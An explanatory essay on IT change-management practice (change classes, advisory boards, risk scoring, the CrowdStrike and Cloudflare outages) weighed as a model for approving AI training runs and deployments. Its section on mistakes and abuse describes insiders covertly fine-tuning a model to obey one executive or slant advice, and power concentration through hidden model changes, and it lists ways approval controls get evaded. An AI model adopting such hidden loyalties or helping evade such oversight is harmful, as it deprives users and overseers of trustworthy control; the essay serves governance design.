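# Change classes and change advisory boards as a model for approving AI training runs and deployments

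## What change classes and change advisory boards are

IT change management is the set of procedures an organisation uses to decide who may change its computer systems, on what evidence, and how to undo a change that goes wrong. It exists mainly to protect the production environment, the live systems that staff and customers depend on. The organisation sorts proposed changes into classes by risk and urgency, and gives each class a *change authority*, the person, group or automated check authorised to approve those changes. Routine changes may need no new decision. The riskiest go to a *change advisory board* (CAB), a group from several departments that reviews them and either advises on them or approves them.

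Companies that build AI models have a similar sorting problem. Their staff constantly start training runs and deploy models. Most of these steps are harmless, but a few could do great damage. Whether the IT department's method would suit these companies depends on how it works in practice, which is easiest to see by following a single change.

### One change, from request to review

Suppose a bank must upgrade the database that holds its customers' balances because the supplier will soon stop issuing security fixes for the old version. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, gives a sample ten-step process for such a change in its guide *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*. The institute expects each organisation to adapt the steps to its own needs. *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026) has since replaced that text.

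A database administrator begins by writing a *change request*, which describes the upgrade, its risks, the systems it affects and the tests the team will run. The request also contains a rollback plan, the procedure for restoring the old version if the new one fails. This plan needs some thought for a database, because restoring last night's copy would erase any payments customers made after the switch.

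The bank then assesses the upgrade, weighing its cost against its benefit and looking for side effects, including regulatory ones. For example, the new version might break the program that compiles the bank's monthly return to its banking supervisor. A database team may well not know about such effects, which is the main reason for bringing other departments into the decision.

An upgrade to a bank's core records is a *normal change*, so somebody must assess and authorise it individually. A *standard change*, such as swapping a failed disk, is approved in advance, and an *emergency change* takes a shortened route with a review afterwards. The upgrade's wide impact probably also makes it a *major change*, so it goes to the change advisory board (CAB). The board can authorise the upgrade, reject it or ask for more information, and it ranks the upgrade against the other changes waiting. The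 bank then enters the work in a published change schedule, so that it does not fall on the same night as the payroll, and assigns one person to implement it and another to test it.

In the institute's sequence, the board decides before the team tests the upgrade in a pre-production environment, which should be as close a copy of the live system as possible. After the tests, somebody approves the change a second time before it goes live. The bank therefore gives two permissions, one to do the work and one to release the result to customers. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a US university's page on the same practice, has six steps and only one authorisation, which comes before building and testing. The difference matters when a test may reveal something that nobody could have known when the board first decided.

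Moving a change to the live system requires *separation of duties*, meaning that nobody may both make a change and approve it. The IIA also wants the person who moves the change into production to be independent of the developers who prepared it. Auditors can check this by reviewing account access, since a developer's account should not reach beyond the development environment. If a team is too small to split the roles, the IIA accepts monitoring after the fact instead.

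Once the upgrade is live, the bank reviews whether it worked, whether staff followed the process, and how far the result differed from the plan. If the upgrade has failed, the team carries out the rollback plan. Otherwise, the team records the lessons and closes the request.

### Where the practice comes from

Engineers controlled changes this way before IT departments did. *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* traces the discipline, known as configuration management, to American missile work in the 1950s, when staff found they had prototypes in orbit and poor records of the changes made to them. The US Air Force issued a regulation on the subject in 1962 and a detailed manual in 1964. The manual centered on the baseline, an approved description of the system used as the reference point for later work.

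Early users learned that the size of the unit under control matters. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) describes an Air Force project office that registered 115 pieces of equipment as separate items. The office then had to review and approve 115 specifications, and most of the items needed their own inspection and two design reviews. The paperwork overwhelmed the small staff, and the burden eased only when the office began to treat a package of items as one. Registering too few items also caused trouble, because each review became unwieldy.

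The best-known change board of that period belonged to the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in their spacecraft in January 1967, NASA had to rebuild much of the craft against a deadline, and the programme manager, George Low, ran every change through a Configuration Control Board. Low wrote in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes, approved 1,341 and rejected 356. He considered this rejection rate, about 21%, to be small and explained that earlier reviews had already removed proposals that were not mandatory for flight safety. Lower-level panels handled minor hardware changes early in development, so these changes were effectively a separate class. The board still reviewed some small items itself, examining a small piece of plastic for the astronauts' ballpoint pen in the same technical detail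 as a new hatch. Low, who chaired the board and was therefore judging his own work, later found few if any of its decisions to regret.

Computing already had its own change procedures when the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency began compiling recommendations for running IT services in the 1980s. Those recommendations became ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, which is now owned by the company PeopleCert. ITIL is guidance, and only individuals can be certified in it, so a company that calls its change process "ITIL-compliant" has not passed an official examination of that process.

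Up to its 2011 edition, ITIL called the practice change management. ITIL 4, published in 2019, first renamed it change control and then, after complaints from the industry, change enablement, according to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*. ITIL 4 also introduced the change authority, partly to correct a widespread belief that every change had to go before the CAB. The current edition, ITIL (Version 5), dates from January 2026. Jouravlev and Griffith, in *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, call it "evolution rather than revolution", which seems fair for change classes. The glossary entry reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* keeps the name change enablement and defines the practice by its familiar tasks of assessing risk, authorising changes and managing the schedule. PeopleCert planned the detailed practice guides for the second half of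 2026, and these may refine how ITIL describes the individual classes. The definitions of standard, normal and emergency changes in general use are those of ITIL 4.

Accounting law gave the practice a second purpose. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after what *Auditing Standard No. 2* called "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance". That standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee audit firms. Section 404 of the Act requires the managers of listed companies to assess the controls behind their financial reports, and it provides for outside auditors to report on that assessment. Software produces the figures in those reports, so if a programmer could change how a ledger calculates interest without anyone noticing, the accounts could be wrong even if the accountants made no mistakes. Auditors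 therefore look for evidence that somebody authorised each change to the systems concerned. According to *Change management*, the accounting firm Wipfli's advice to financial institutions, auditors pull individual change tickets and check that staff made the changes appropriately. Supervisors may check the same thing at institutions the Act doesn't cover. For example, the US regulator of credit unions announced a booklet for bank examiners that covers change management (NCUA, 2024).

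A company can therefore have good reason to keep its approval records even if the approvals catch few faults, because outsiders can use the records as evidence.

### Training runs, fine-tuning, FLOP and deployment

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A *training run* is a computing job that creates or changes those weights. In pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to specialise it or give it a particular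 style.

Developers measure the size of a run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million fragments would need about 6 × 10¹⁸, a millionth as much. Both runs alter the weights, and even the smaller one can change how the model treats a particular subject or person.

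*Deployment* means making a model available for use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *internal deployment*, where only the organisation that developed a system can use it, from external deployment to the public or to private customers. Its definition of a "system" includes the model's weights as well as components such as standing prompts and the databases the model can consult. This matters when deciding what counts as a change, because an engineer can alter a model's behaviour by editing a prompt, without a training run.

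### Mistakes and abuse

An approval scheme may address two very different dangers to the same systems. The first is an honest mistake, such as the bank's administrator running the upgrade on the wrong server. At an AI company, an engineer might set up a grading procedure that inadvertently rewards confident answers over true ones, producing a model that misleads its users.

The second is abuse, where an insider trains or alters a model for private ends. They might fine-tune a model to slant its advice towards a political faction, or to follow one executive's orders while appearing to serve every customer alike. The insider could be the chief executive or a junior engineer with more access than the job requires.

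At a bank, abuse of this kind usually means theft, but with very capable AI it could also lead to a concentration of power. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it unlawfully, has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. That need is a weaker check if models can do much of the work and one person has secretly decided whose instructions they follow. Every copy of the model also contains the hidden change, so it could reach government offices and private firms at the same time.

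Stix and colleagues describe a related scenario in which a developer, out of public view, uses its best systems internally to automate its own research and pulls further and further ahead of its rivals. They argue that this undetected accumulation of power could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The scenario is hypothetical, and it concerns the power of a company more than that of one employee, although the difference is smaller when the employee runs the company.

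Separation of duties helps against both mistakes and abuse. UNT System's *IT Change Management Standard*, from a Texas university system, presents it as a guard against fraudulent, malicious, unauthorised and unintentional changes. A second person may spot a slip and may also get in a wrongdoer's way, but each danger calls for a different kind of second person. The best person to catch a slip is often a close colleague who knows the system well. That closeness is a weakness against abuse, because the colleague may trust the requester too readily, depend on the requester for promotion, or be in on the plan.

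Other controls work better against honest mistakes than against deliberate misconduct, or the reverse. A change request is only as good as the description in it, and a dishonest engineer may describe the change inaccurately. Tests catch accidental faults, but an insider who knows the tests can prepare a change that passes them. A rollback plan is useful only once somebody has noticed the problem. The IIA recommends comparing the changes in the live system with the list of approved ones, and keeping audit trails that nobody can manipulate or destroy. These measures make a secret change harder to hide, but they do very little about a bad idea that every reviewer approved in good faith.

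Auditors have long treated abuse as harder to catch than error. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) says that a company's controls are usually more likely to miss a misstatement due to fraud than one due to error. This is a working assumption for planning audits and isn't based on a measured rate, but it fits the reasoning above. The standard also highlights *management override*, in which senior people set aside the controls that bind everyone else. This risk may be especially serious at smaller companies, where senior managers carry out many of the controls themselves, so the PCAOB suggests closer oversight there by the board's audit committee.

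In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Low recalls that engineers, flight controllers, astronauts' representatives and contractors had heated technical arguments at meetings of Apollo's board, and that he then explained each decision openly to the people who liked it least. It is hard to think of a better way to catch mistakes. But Low made every decision himself. If the chairman had been the danger, the other members could have objected and told others what they had seen, but they had no vote to stop him.

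## Sorting IT changes into classes

The Apollo board considered 1,697 changes in about two years. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING closed about 175,000 change tickets for its live systems from November 2022 to October 2023. That is roughly 480 a day, far more than any board could discuss, so most changes have to fall into classes that don't need board review.

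### Standard, normal and emergency changes, and where "major" fits

ITIL describes three classes of change. ServiceNow, which sells software for running the process, defines them in its manual page *Change types* (2025). A standard change is low-risk, fairly common and approved in advance, and it follows a set procedure that has worked before. An emergency change cannot wait, because a service has failed or is about to. A normal change is any other change.

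The normal class is therefore very broad. It could include both a correction to one department's website and the replacement of a bank's payment system, so organisations often divide it by risk. The riskiest normal changes are usually called "major". Under the University of Central Florida's *IT Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017), for example, a normal change may be major, with high risk and high impact, or minor.

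Some organisations use different classes. The University of Missouri System's *Change Management Policy* sorts changes into standard, minor, major and emergency, with no class called normal. The University of North Carolina's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management* adds an "operational" class below standard for daily work that harms no service and needs no outage. The same change can therefore have different labels at different organisations, so anyone comparing two schemes should look at who approves which changes.

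| Class | Example | Usual approver |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restarting a service by a documented procedure | The system's owner or the board approves the procedure once, and each restart needs no further approval |
| Normal, low or moderate risk | Releasing a new version of one department's application | A manager, supervisor or peer |
| Major (normal, high risk) | Upgrading the database that holds a bank's customer balances | The change advisory board, usually after the system's owner |
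| Emergency | Closing a security hole that attackers are already using | A director or a small emergency group, with a review afterwards |

### Virginia Tech's rules

Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard*, whose first version dates from June 2026, makes the classes binding for the university's critical systems and for systems that handle high-risk data. It calls a standard change a "routine change", and it counts changes to hardware, software and configuration (the settings that control how a system behaves).

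The *change owner*, the supervisor or manager directly responsible for the system, gives most approvals. For a routine change, the owner approves a written procedure, which authorised staff may use whenever they need to. Each use still leaves a record that identifies the procedure. For a normal change of low or moderate risk, the owner approves the individual change. A high-risk change needs approval from both the owner and the change manager, who speaks for the consensus of the change advisory board. The board must also see any normal change that involves several IT units or could do significant harm if it went wrong.

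In an emergency, technical staff can act on authority that the university should already have written into their job descriptions. The owner signs the record later, which under the standard is an acknowledgement because the change has already happened. Other universities require approval before an emergency change. At Missouri, for example, it must come from a member of an executive group of directors.

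The Virginia Tech standard has a gap in its separation of duties. If the owner is also the person proposing or making a low- or moderate-risk change, a peer or supervisor "should" approve it instead. The standard uses "must" for firm requirements, so this is only a recommendation, and an owner who rated their own change as moderate could approve it without breaking a mandatory rule. Most owners would have no bad motive for doing so, but a scheme meant to stop insiders from abusing their access would need to use "must" here.

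### How a change becomes standard, and how it should stop being standard

Whoever approves a standard change approves every future use of the procedure, including by people they have never met, so organisations ask for some evidence first.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* lets staff propose a type of change as standard if its three most recent instances all succeeded and it has the other features of a standard change. A change counts as unsuccessful if staff had to back it out, left it incomplete or ran outside the scheduled time. The proposal then goes to the board, and the person who submitted it can no longer edit it.

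Three successes are weak evidence of safety. A type of change that fails one time in ten has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of succeeding three times in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the university would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Both calculations assume that each attempt is independent and equally risky. Few teams could wait that long, so standard status has to depend mainly on how little damage a failure could do and how easily staff could undo it.

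Rules for withdrawing standard status are less common than rules for granting it. Under Vanderbilt University's *Change Management Process* (2021), the board reviews a standard change that fails and considers whether that type of change should still be standard. Virginia Tech requires a review after a failed routine change, which should look for the root cause and recommend revisions to the procedure. It also advises staff to reassess procedures periodically as the surrounding systems change.

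Waiting for a failure before withdrawing a procedure's status is reasonable if the first failure will be small. Otherwise, a procedure should lose its status when the system it acts on changes substantially or when staff want to use it on something new, at least until somebody reassesses it. An expiry date would also help, because a procedure nobody has looked at for years probably describes a system that no longer exists. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Practical Guide* lists outdated procedures among the common pitfalls, along with using the routine process for one-off work.

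Standard status can also be abused, since nobody reviews each change beforehand. An engineer could log a change under an approved procedure and do something else. UNC's board audits standard changes, which would help if the auditors compared what the procedure should have altered with what actually changed. Checking only that a record exists would miss the deception.

### How organisations score risk

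A normal change needs a risk rating, which determines who should approve it. Virginia Tech uses a form with six questions, each answered low, moderate or high. The questions cover the number of users affected, the consequences of failure, the number of IT teams involved, whether staff can test the change and undo it, its timing, and any overlap with other work. The highest answer sets the rating. If staff can neither test a change realistically nor undo it easily, it is high risk even if the other five answers are low.

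Vanderbilt adds up points instead. Its form has four questions, similar to the first four at Virginia Tech, and each answer scores 1, 2 or 4. A total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is medium and anything above 10 is high. A change is therefore low risk only if every answer scores 1, but it can have two top scores and still be medium. The untestable, irreversible change from the last paragraph would be medium, at 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points. A change with the top score for both users affected and business importance would also be medium, at 10 points, if one team could make it, test it and reverse it easily.

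Adding points lets reassuring answers offset an alarming one. That may be fine for everyday risks, but it is a bad rule when a single feature, such as irreversibility, is enough to make a change dangerous.

UNT System's *Change Enablement Standard* rates risk on a grid of likelihood of success against impact of failure. An untested change to a critical service that most people use is very high risk. The same change drops to moderate once it has a record of success and full testing. A change with the lowest impact is always low risk, even if nobody has tested or tried it before. The rating therefore depends heavily on the impact estimate, which the person proposing the change supplies.

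ING's tool gives each change a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines factors that affect the probability of failure, such as the complexity of the deployment and the history of incidents, with factors that affect the potential damage, such as how well the bank could recover. A score of 0 to 33 is low risk, 34 to 59 is medium and 60 or above is high. The people who approve a change see its score when they decide whether it is ready. The bank keeps the exact rules and weights confidential. The tool draws on change tickets and an inventory of the bank's systems, so the quality of its scores depends on the data staff have entered there.

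At the University of Texas at Austin, a requester and approver who both disagree with a change's score can appeal to the board. The university's service team also reviews changes that went to the board despite scoring too low to need it. This review can reveal wasted board time, but it misses the more dangerous mistake, which is a risky change that never reached the board. Finding those changes would require someone to re-score a sample of the changes that scored low.

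### How well the scores predict trouble

Two studies from 2026 tested risk scores against what happened after the changes. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on the Royal Bank of Canada's records with the bank's questionnaire, which the person requesting a change fills in. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small flowcharts, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 28 facts about a change, including how many other systems depend on the application and how closely the request resembles past changes that caused incidents.

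The researchers had about 183 examples of changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, and they added several times as many that did not. They tested the model on 203 changes kept out of the training data. Of these, 35 had caused major incidents, and the model rated 22 of the 35 as medium or high risk. Its *recall*, the share of bad changes it catches, was therefore 63%, compared with about 20% for the questionnaire.

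The test included only 35 bad changes, so the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 77%, still well above the questionnaire's 20%. A bigger problem is that the questionnaire affected the outcomes. Reviewers presumably took more care with changes it rated as high risk, and may have prevented some incidents. Those changes would then count as safe, and the questionnaire's correct warnings would be left out of its recall. The 20% is therefore probably too low, but these data don't show by how much. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the questionnaire, so part of the model's advantage could come from flagging more changes.

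The most informative of the 28 facts was whether the change was standard, which contributed almost three times as much as the next fact. The bank's classes therefore seem to contain information about risk, even though its questionnaire predicted risk poorly.

The ING study is much larger. Kapel and colleagues linked the bank's 175,000 changes to its incident records and found that about 2.4% had caused a serious incident (the top two of the bank's five priority levels). They tested the existing rule-based score on the last two months of the year, about 30,000 changes, and counted a score of 60 or more as a prediction of trouble.

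The score had a *precision* of 0.04, meaning that about 4 of every 100 changes the tool flagged as high risk caused a serious incident. At the year's average rate, 100 changes picked at random would have included two or three that did.

The researchers also measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which shows how well a score ranks changes regardless of the cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen change that caused an incident has a higher score than a randomly chosen change that did not, with a tie counting as half. ING's rule-based score had an AUC of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random ranking.

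A third figure in the study is easy to misread. The rule-based score had a "weighted recall" of 0.56, which Kapel and colleagues interpret as catching 56% of the relevant cases. Their formula gives something else. It takes the share of bad changes that the tool classified correctly and the share of safe changes that it classified correctly, then weights each share by the size of its group:

weighted recall = (bad changes ÷ all changes) × (bad changes classified correctly ÷ bad changes) + (safe changes ÷ all changes) × (safe changes classified correctly ÷ safe changes)

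The group sizes cancel, which leaves the number of correct classifications divided by the number of changes, or overall accuracy. Safe changes dominate this measure because they are about 97.6% of the total. A tool that never flagged anything would score about 0.976 while catching no bad changes. The study also gives extra weight to severe incidents, but the same tool would still score roughly 0.89 to 0.93 with that weighting, about level with the best trained model's 0.93. The study does not report the share of bad changes that ING's score caught.

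The models that Kapel and colleagues trained on ING's data ranked changes somewhat better, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.71, but their precision was only 0.02 to 0.05. The wording of the change request and the responsible team influenced the best model most. Several factors that the bank's rules rely on, such as deployment complexity, had little influence.

ING designed its score to reflect potential damage as well as the probability of failure. A change to a vital system may therefore deserve a high score even if it will probably go well, but a test based only on whether an incident followed will count that score as a mistake. The extra care that follows a high score may also have prevented some incidents at ING, as at the Canadian bank. Even so, an AUC of 0.55 is too low to treat the score as a forecast of incidents.

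Researchers at both banks avoided large language models for the scoring. The Canadian team did so because an auditor must be able to reproduce a rating and trace how the system reached it.

### Why most alarms are false

Low precision is hard to avoid if bad changes are rare. In the Canadian test, the model correctly flagged 22 bad changes and wrongly flagged 18 of the 168 safe ones, so its precision was 22 ÷ 40, or 0.55. Bad changes made up 17% of that test set because the researchers had deliberately included many of them, whereas a bank's real workload contains far fewer.

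Suppose a bank makes 10,000 changes and 2.4% of them cause serious incidents, as at ING. That gives 240 bad changes and 9,760 safe ones. If the Canadian model performed as it did in its test, it would catch 63% of the bad changes, or about 151, and miss the other 89. It would also flag 18 of every 168 safe changes, or about 1,046 in total. Reviewers would therefore get 1,197 alarms, about 13% of them correct. This calculation combines two banks' figures for illustration, and neither bank has reported such a result.

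The model would still be useful. A random selection of 1,197 changes would contain only about 29 bad ones, and reviewers would find about five times as many by checking the changes the model flags. But they would also check roughly seven safe changes for every bad one, and after enough false alarms they might start approving everything. Kapel and colleagues recommend using such scores to rank changes for attention, with experts dismissing the obvious false alarms, rather than as yes-or-no verdicts.

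### How changes end up in too low a class

The requester usually writes the first description of a change and often assigns its first risk rating. They may underestimate the danger in good faith, because they may not know which other systems depend on theirs or what went wrong last time. Arulpragasam and colleagues found that the Canadian bank's ratings clustered heavily at "low risk", even among changes that later caused incidents.

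Requesters also have reasons to understate risk. At Vanderbilt, the recommended lead time is one business day for a low-risk change and 14 for a high-risk one, which also has to go before the board. An engineer with a deadline could save more than two weeks by giving answers that lower the risk rating. According to Arulpragasam and colleagues, people who understand the scoring rules can answer in ways that make a change appear less risky. Vanderbilt asks both the owner's manager and the change manager to check the rating. Those checks help, although reviewers at the Canadian bank spend an average of only ten minutes on a change.

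Teams can also stay below a threshold by splitting a change. Missouri's policy treats work on a non-critical service as major if it causes more than four hours of downtime or affects more than 50 people. A team planning a six-hour outage could file two requests for three hours each, or divide 90 users into two groups of 45. If nothing else made the parts major, a supervisor could approve each one without the board. A developer could likewise split a training run to stay below a compute limit.

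Dividing work into stages can also make it safer. If the team upgrades 45 users, waits to see whether anything breaks and then upgrades the rest, a fault will reach only half as many people. The problem arises when each stage is rated separately. An organisation can avoid this by rating the combined total of a team's related requests over a set period, while still encouraging the team to proceed in stages.

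### Configuration changes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

A change can also get fewer checks because of its technical form. The security company CrowdStrike had two routes for updating its Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. New sensor code went through extensive testing and then a staged release, first inside CrowdStrike and later to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the patterns the sensor looked for took a faster route with no staged release, because they were "configuration data", as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains.

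On 19 July 2024 one of these pattern updates crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch introduced that February. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and early updates all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to put a specific condition there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash. The automatic checker had approved the update because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

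CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices by then (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

CrowdStrike had already released four updates of this type without trouble, and it gives that record as one of its reasons for releasing the July update. Four successes in a row would have met the track-record test at the University of Texas at Austin. But none of the four had used the faulty part of the system, so they were no evidence of what would happen when an update did.

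A board would probably not have noticed the missing value either, and it could hardly have met for every update when CrowdStrike sometimes sent out 10 to 12 a day. A staged release would have been a better safeguard, because the company could have stopped after the first few crashes. CrowdStrike reached the same conclusion and now releases these updates in stages. It also now treats them as code. Adam Meyers, one of its executives, told a congressional subcommittee that it had not done so before because they were "strictly configuration information", The Record reported.

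Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security hole (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off. This must have seemed less risky than the security change, because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. But they turned it off through a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Turning it off exposed an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for about 25 minutes.

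The engineers had followed a written procedure for turning off rules. The company had used it successfully several times, but never on this kind of rule. Virginia Tech's definition of a routine change allows a procedure's "parameters" to vary, and the choice of which rule to turn off could easily be treated as a parameter. A pre-approved procedure therefore needs to specify the range of cases that staff have tried, and any change outside that range needs to go back to the normal class.

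Cloudflare had suffered another global outage from a configuration change less than three weeks earlier and had not finished the work meant to prevent a repeat. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic health checks and rollback, as it already did with software.

Risk forms could address this danger by including a question about how many machines or people a change will reach before anyone could stop it. Virginia Tech's six questions cover how many users a change affects but not how fast it spreads. A switch-off expected to affect no users could therefore score low on that question even if it was going to every server at once.

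## Running a change advisory board and judging whether it helps

When a change's risk rating requires review by the change advisory board, the board has to find problems that the requester, the tests and the requester's manager all missed, often with only minutes for each change. Several colleges and universities publish their boards' rules, which give a fair picture of a board's routine.

### From submission to review

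At Brigham Young University, an engineer with a medium- or high-risk change must submit it by 9 a.m. on the day of the weekly board meeting, and the team makes the change the following week. BYU's *Change Toolkit* asks for a summary, a full description, a verification plan and a contingency plan. The verification plan lists the tests that will show whether the change worked and names the people who will run them. The contingency plan gives the conditions for undoing the change. In the university's example, the team goes back to the old version of a database if the error rate passes 5% within ten minutes. Agreeing on that threshold beforehand helps because a tired team with a half-working database will want to keep trying.

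Before the board decides, the change manager reviews the request's documents and risk assessment, and the manager of the affected service confirms that the change is ready. At Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), an approver must likewise accept the business case first. Weak requests still reach the board, and BYU lists incomplete or vague documents as the main reason for rejections. *Change Advisory Board (CAB) Operations* (2026), the procedure of Horry-Georgetown Technical College (HGTC) in South Carolina, bars the board from reviewing incomplete requests.

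BYU also wants campus-wide announcements to go out two to three weeks before the work. A team that submits at the deadline will therefore have announced its change before the board approves it, which must make the board more reluctant to refuse.

The board's members represent different parts of the organisation. BYU's board includes people from architecture, operations, networks, security and data, among others. If a board were reviewing the bank's database upgrade described earlier, the security member might ask who could read customer records during the move. HGTC requires members to attend the board's meeting every Wednesday at 3 p.m., because absent members can't ask their questions.

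At the meeting, the engineer explains the change and members ask about risk, testing, rollback and communication. GCU, a university in Arizona, advises its board to hold a change back if clients don't know about it, if the security review is unfinished, or if the design is too complex for a quick discussion. So the board mainly checks that somebody has already done the detailed technical review.

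HGTC's board can approve, defer or reject a change. BYU tells engineers to expect either approval or approval with modifications, although its board does reject some requests. Under Reed College's *Change Advisory Board (CAB) Procedure*, a rejected request goes back to its author for revision, so a rejection there may only mean a delay. Anyone comparing boards' approval rates needs to know how each board counts deferred, modified and returned requests.

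Reed's board also resolves clashes in the published change schedule. If two teams restart connected systems on the same night and something breaks, neither can easily tell whose work caused it. A board can prevent such a clash without understanding either change in depth.

HGTC records each decision and the reasons for it in a register. The reasons are probably the most valuable part of the record, because an auditor who finds only the word "approved" can't tell what the board considered. Griffith University in Australia logs decisions during the meeting and sends them to the people concerned within three working days, according to its *CAB ToR*. Reed's board reviews failed changes and emergency changes to work out how to prevent a repeat.

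### Who decides when the board only advises

BYU's Change *Approval* Board makes the final decision on medium- and high-risk changes. At HGTC, board members ask questions and make recommendations, and the chief information officer, who chairs the meeting, decides. GCU leaves the decision to the manager of the affected service, even if the board wants modifications. If the two disagree, the board's manager should escalate the disagreement, but GCU's text leaves the recipient's title blank. Under Elon University's *Change Advisory Board Guideline*, members decide by consensus and turn to the IT directors if they can't agree.

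Boards that make the decision and boards that only advise each have a weakness. BYU tells engineers that responsibility for the decision shifts to the board once it approves a change. This reassures engineers, but it may also make the person who understands the change best less careful, while no individual board member feels answerable for the result. With an advisory board, one named person is answerable, but that person can ignore good advice. A simple safeguard is to require the decision-maker to explain in writing why they overruled the board, and to send the explanation to someone who doesn't report to them.

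HGTC's chief information officer chairs the board, approves emergency changes and grants exceptions to the procedure, so the board constrains everyone in the department except its chair.

### The emergency board

Some changes can't wait for the board's next scheduled meeting. UNT System forms a new emergency board for each emergency from members of the ordinary board and other people. Elon's emergency board consists of all the IT directors and has no scheduled meetings. At Griffith, either the change manager or the chief digital officer can approve the change alone, and the ordinary board discusses it later. At BYU, the service manager approves the change and the emergency board reviews it afterwards.

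A smaller group is quicker to assemble, but it may lack the member who would have noticed a side effect. The later review can't prevent the resulting damage, but it can show whether the emergency was real or a team had missed the normal deadline.

### How long a weekly board makes people wait

Suppose a board meets every seven days and requests are equally likely to be ready at any time. A request then waits between zero and seven days for the next meeting, so the average wait is 3.5 days. If the board requests papers two days before each meeting, requests wait an average of 3.5 days for the deadline and two more days for the meeting, or 5.5 days in total.

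| Board's timetable | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, no deadline | 0 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Weekly, papers due two days ahead | 2 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| Twice weekly, evenly spaced, papers due two days ahead | 2 days | 3.75 days | 5.5 days |
| Daily, no deadline | 0 days | 0.5 days | 1 day |

With a weekly board, each deferral adds another seven days. If the board defers one request in ten, the average rises by 0.7 days.

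A wait of 5.5 days hardly matters for a database upgrade that happens every few years. It matters much more for a team that finishes a change every working day, because five changes will be ready to go live together. If each has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The expected number of failures is the same as if the team had released the changes one by one. But when something breaks, any of the five changes could be the cause, and undoing the whole release would also remove four good changes. A long wait also tempts people to call ordinary work an emergency.

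### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from surveys of people who build and run software. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google, studies DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work closely together and automate much of the release process. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people described their organisations' practices and results.

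DORA judged software delivery by four measures: how often a team releases, how long finished code takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and the *change failure rate*, the share of changes that degrade service and need a fix. It then grouped respondents with similar results. The lowest group, about 12% of the sample, typically released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed. The typical failure rate in the other groups was 0–15%.

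Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a board, to approve significant changes. DORA doesn't report how many organisations had such a rule. If half did, about 17% of those with the rule would be low performers, against about 7% of the others, so most organisations with the rule would still not be low performers.

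DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with lower failure rates, as boards intend, and found no evidence that it was. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow releases down, which makes each release larger and more likely to fail, but it gives no figure for the size of this effect.

One sentence in the 2019 report contradicts this argument. It refers to earlier research in which heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that boards were associated with fewer failures. But the source it cites, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 9,200 people, found that external approval had a large negative effect on speed, no effect on the time needed to restore service, and "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". The sentence is therefore almost certainly a slip and is not good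 evidence for either side.

The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, goes further. It reports that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate, and concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reproduces the passage.

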